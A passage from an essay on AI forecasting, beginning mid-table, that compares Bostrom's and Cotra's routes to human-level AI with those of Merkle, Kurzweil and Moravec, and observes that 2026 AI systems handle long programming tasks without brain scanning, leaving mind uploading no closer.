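| Bostrom | The brain's way of learning | Its learning rules and a newborn's basic structure | The machine's own experience | Hardware for 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second, and neuroscience by about 2012 |
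| Cotra | Nothing; the brain only suggests a scale | The brain's capacity, and how training costs grow with size | Training on large amounts of data | The year a project can afford the training compute |

The plans for AI from Merkle, Kurzweil and Bostrom depend on discoveries about how the brain works, while those from Moravec and Cotra need little more than an estimate of its capacity. Of these proposals, only Kurzweil's upload has to reproduce a particular person, and he dates it about ten years after his human-level machine.

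In 2026 AI systems do much of what these forecasters expected from human-level machines, and they were built without scanning a brain. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* describes their success at very large programming jobs with easily checked results, and Alexander writes that AI systems are working through tasks that take a person hours, nearly a full day. Training can evidently produce a great deal of capable software before neuroscientists can explain the brain or anyone can map one. None of these systems contains a record of a person's synapses, so their arrival doesn't show that uploading is any closer, except where they help researchers with scanning and modelling.
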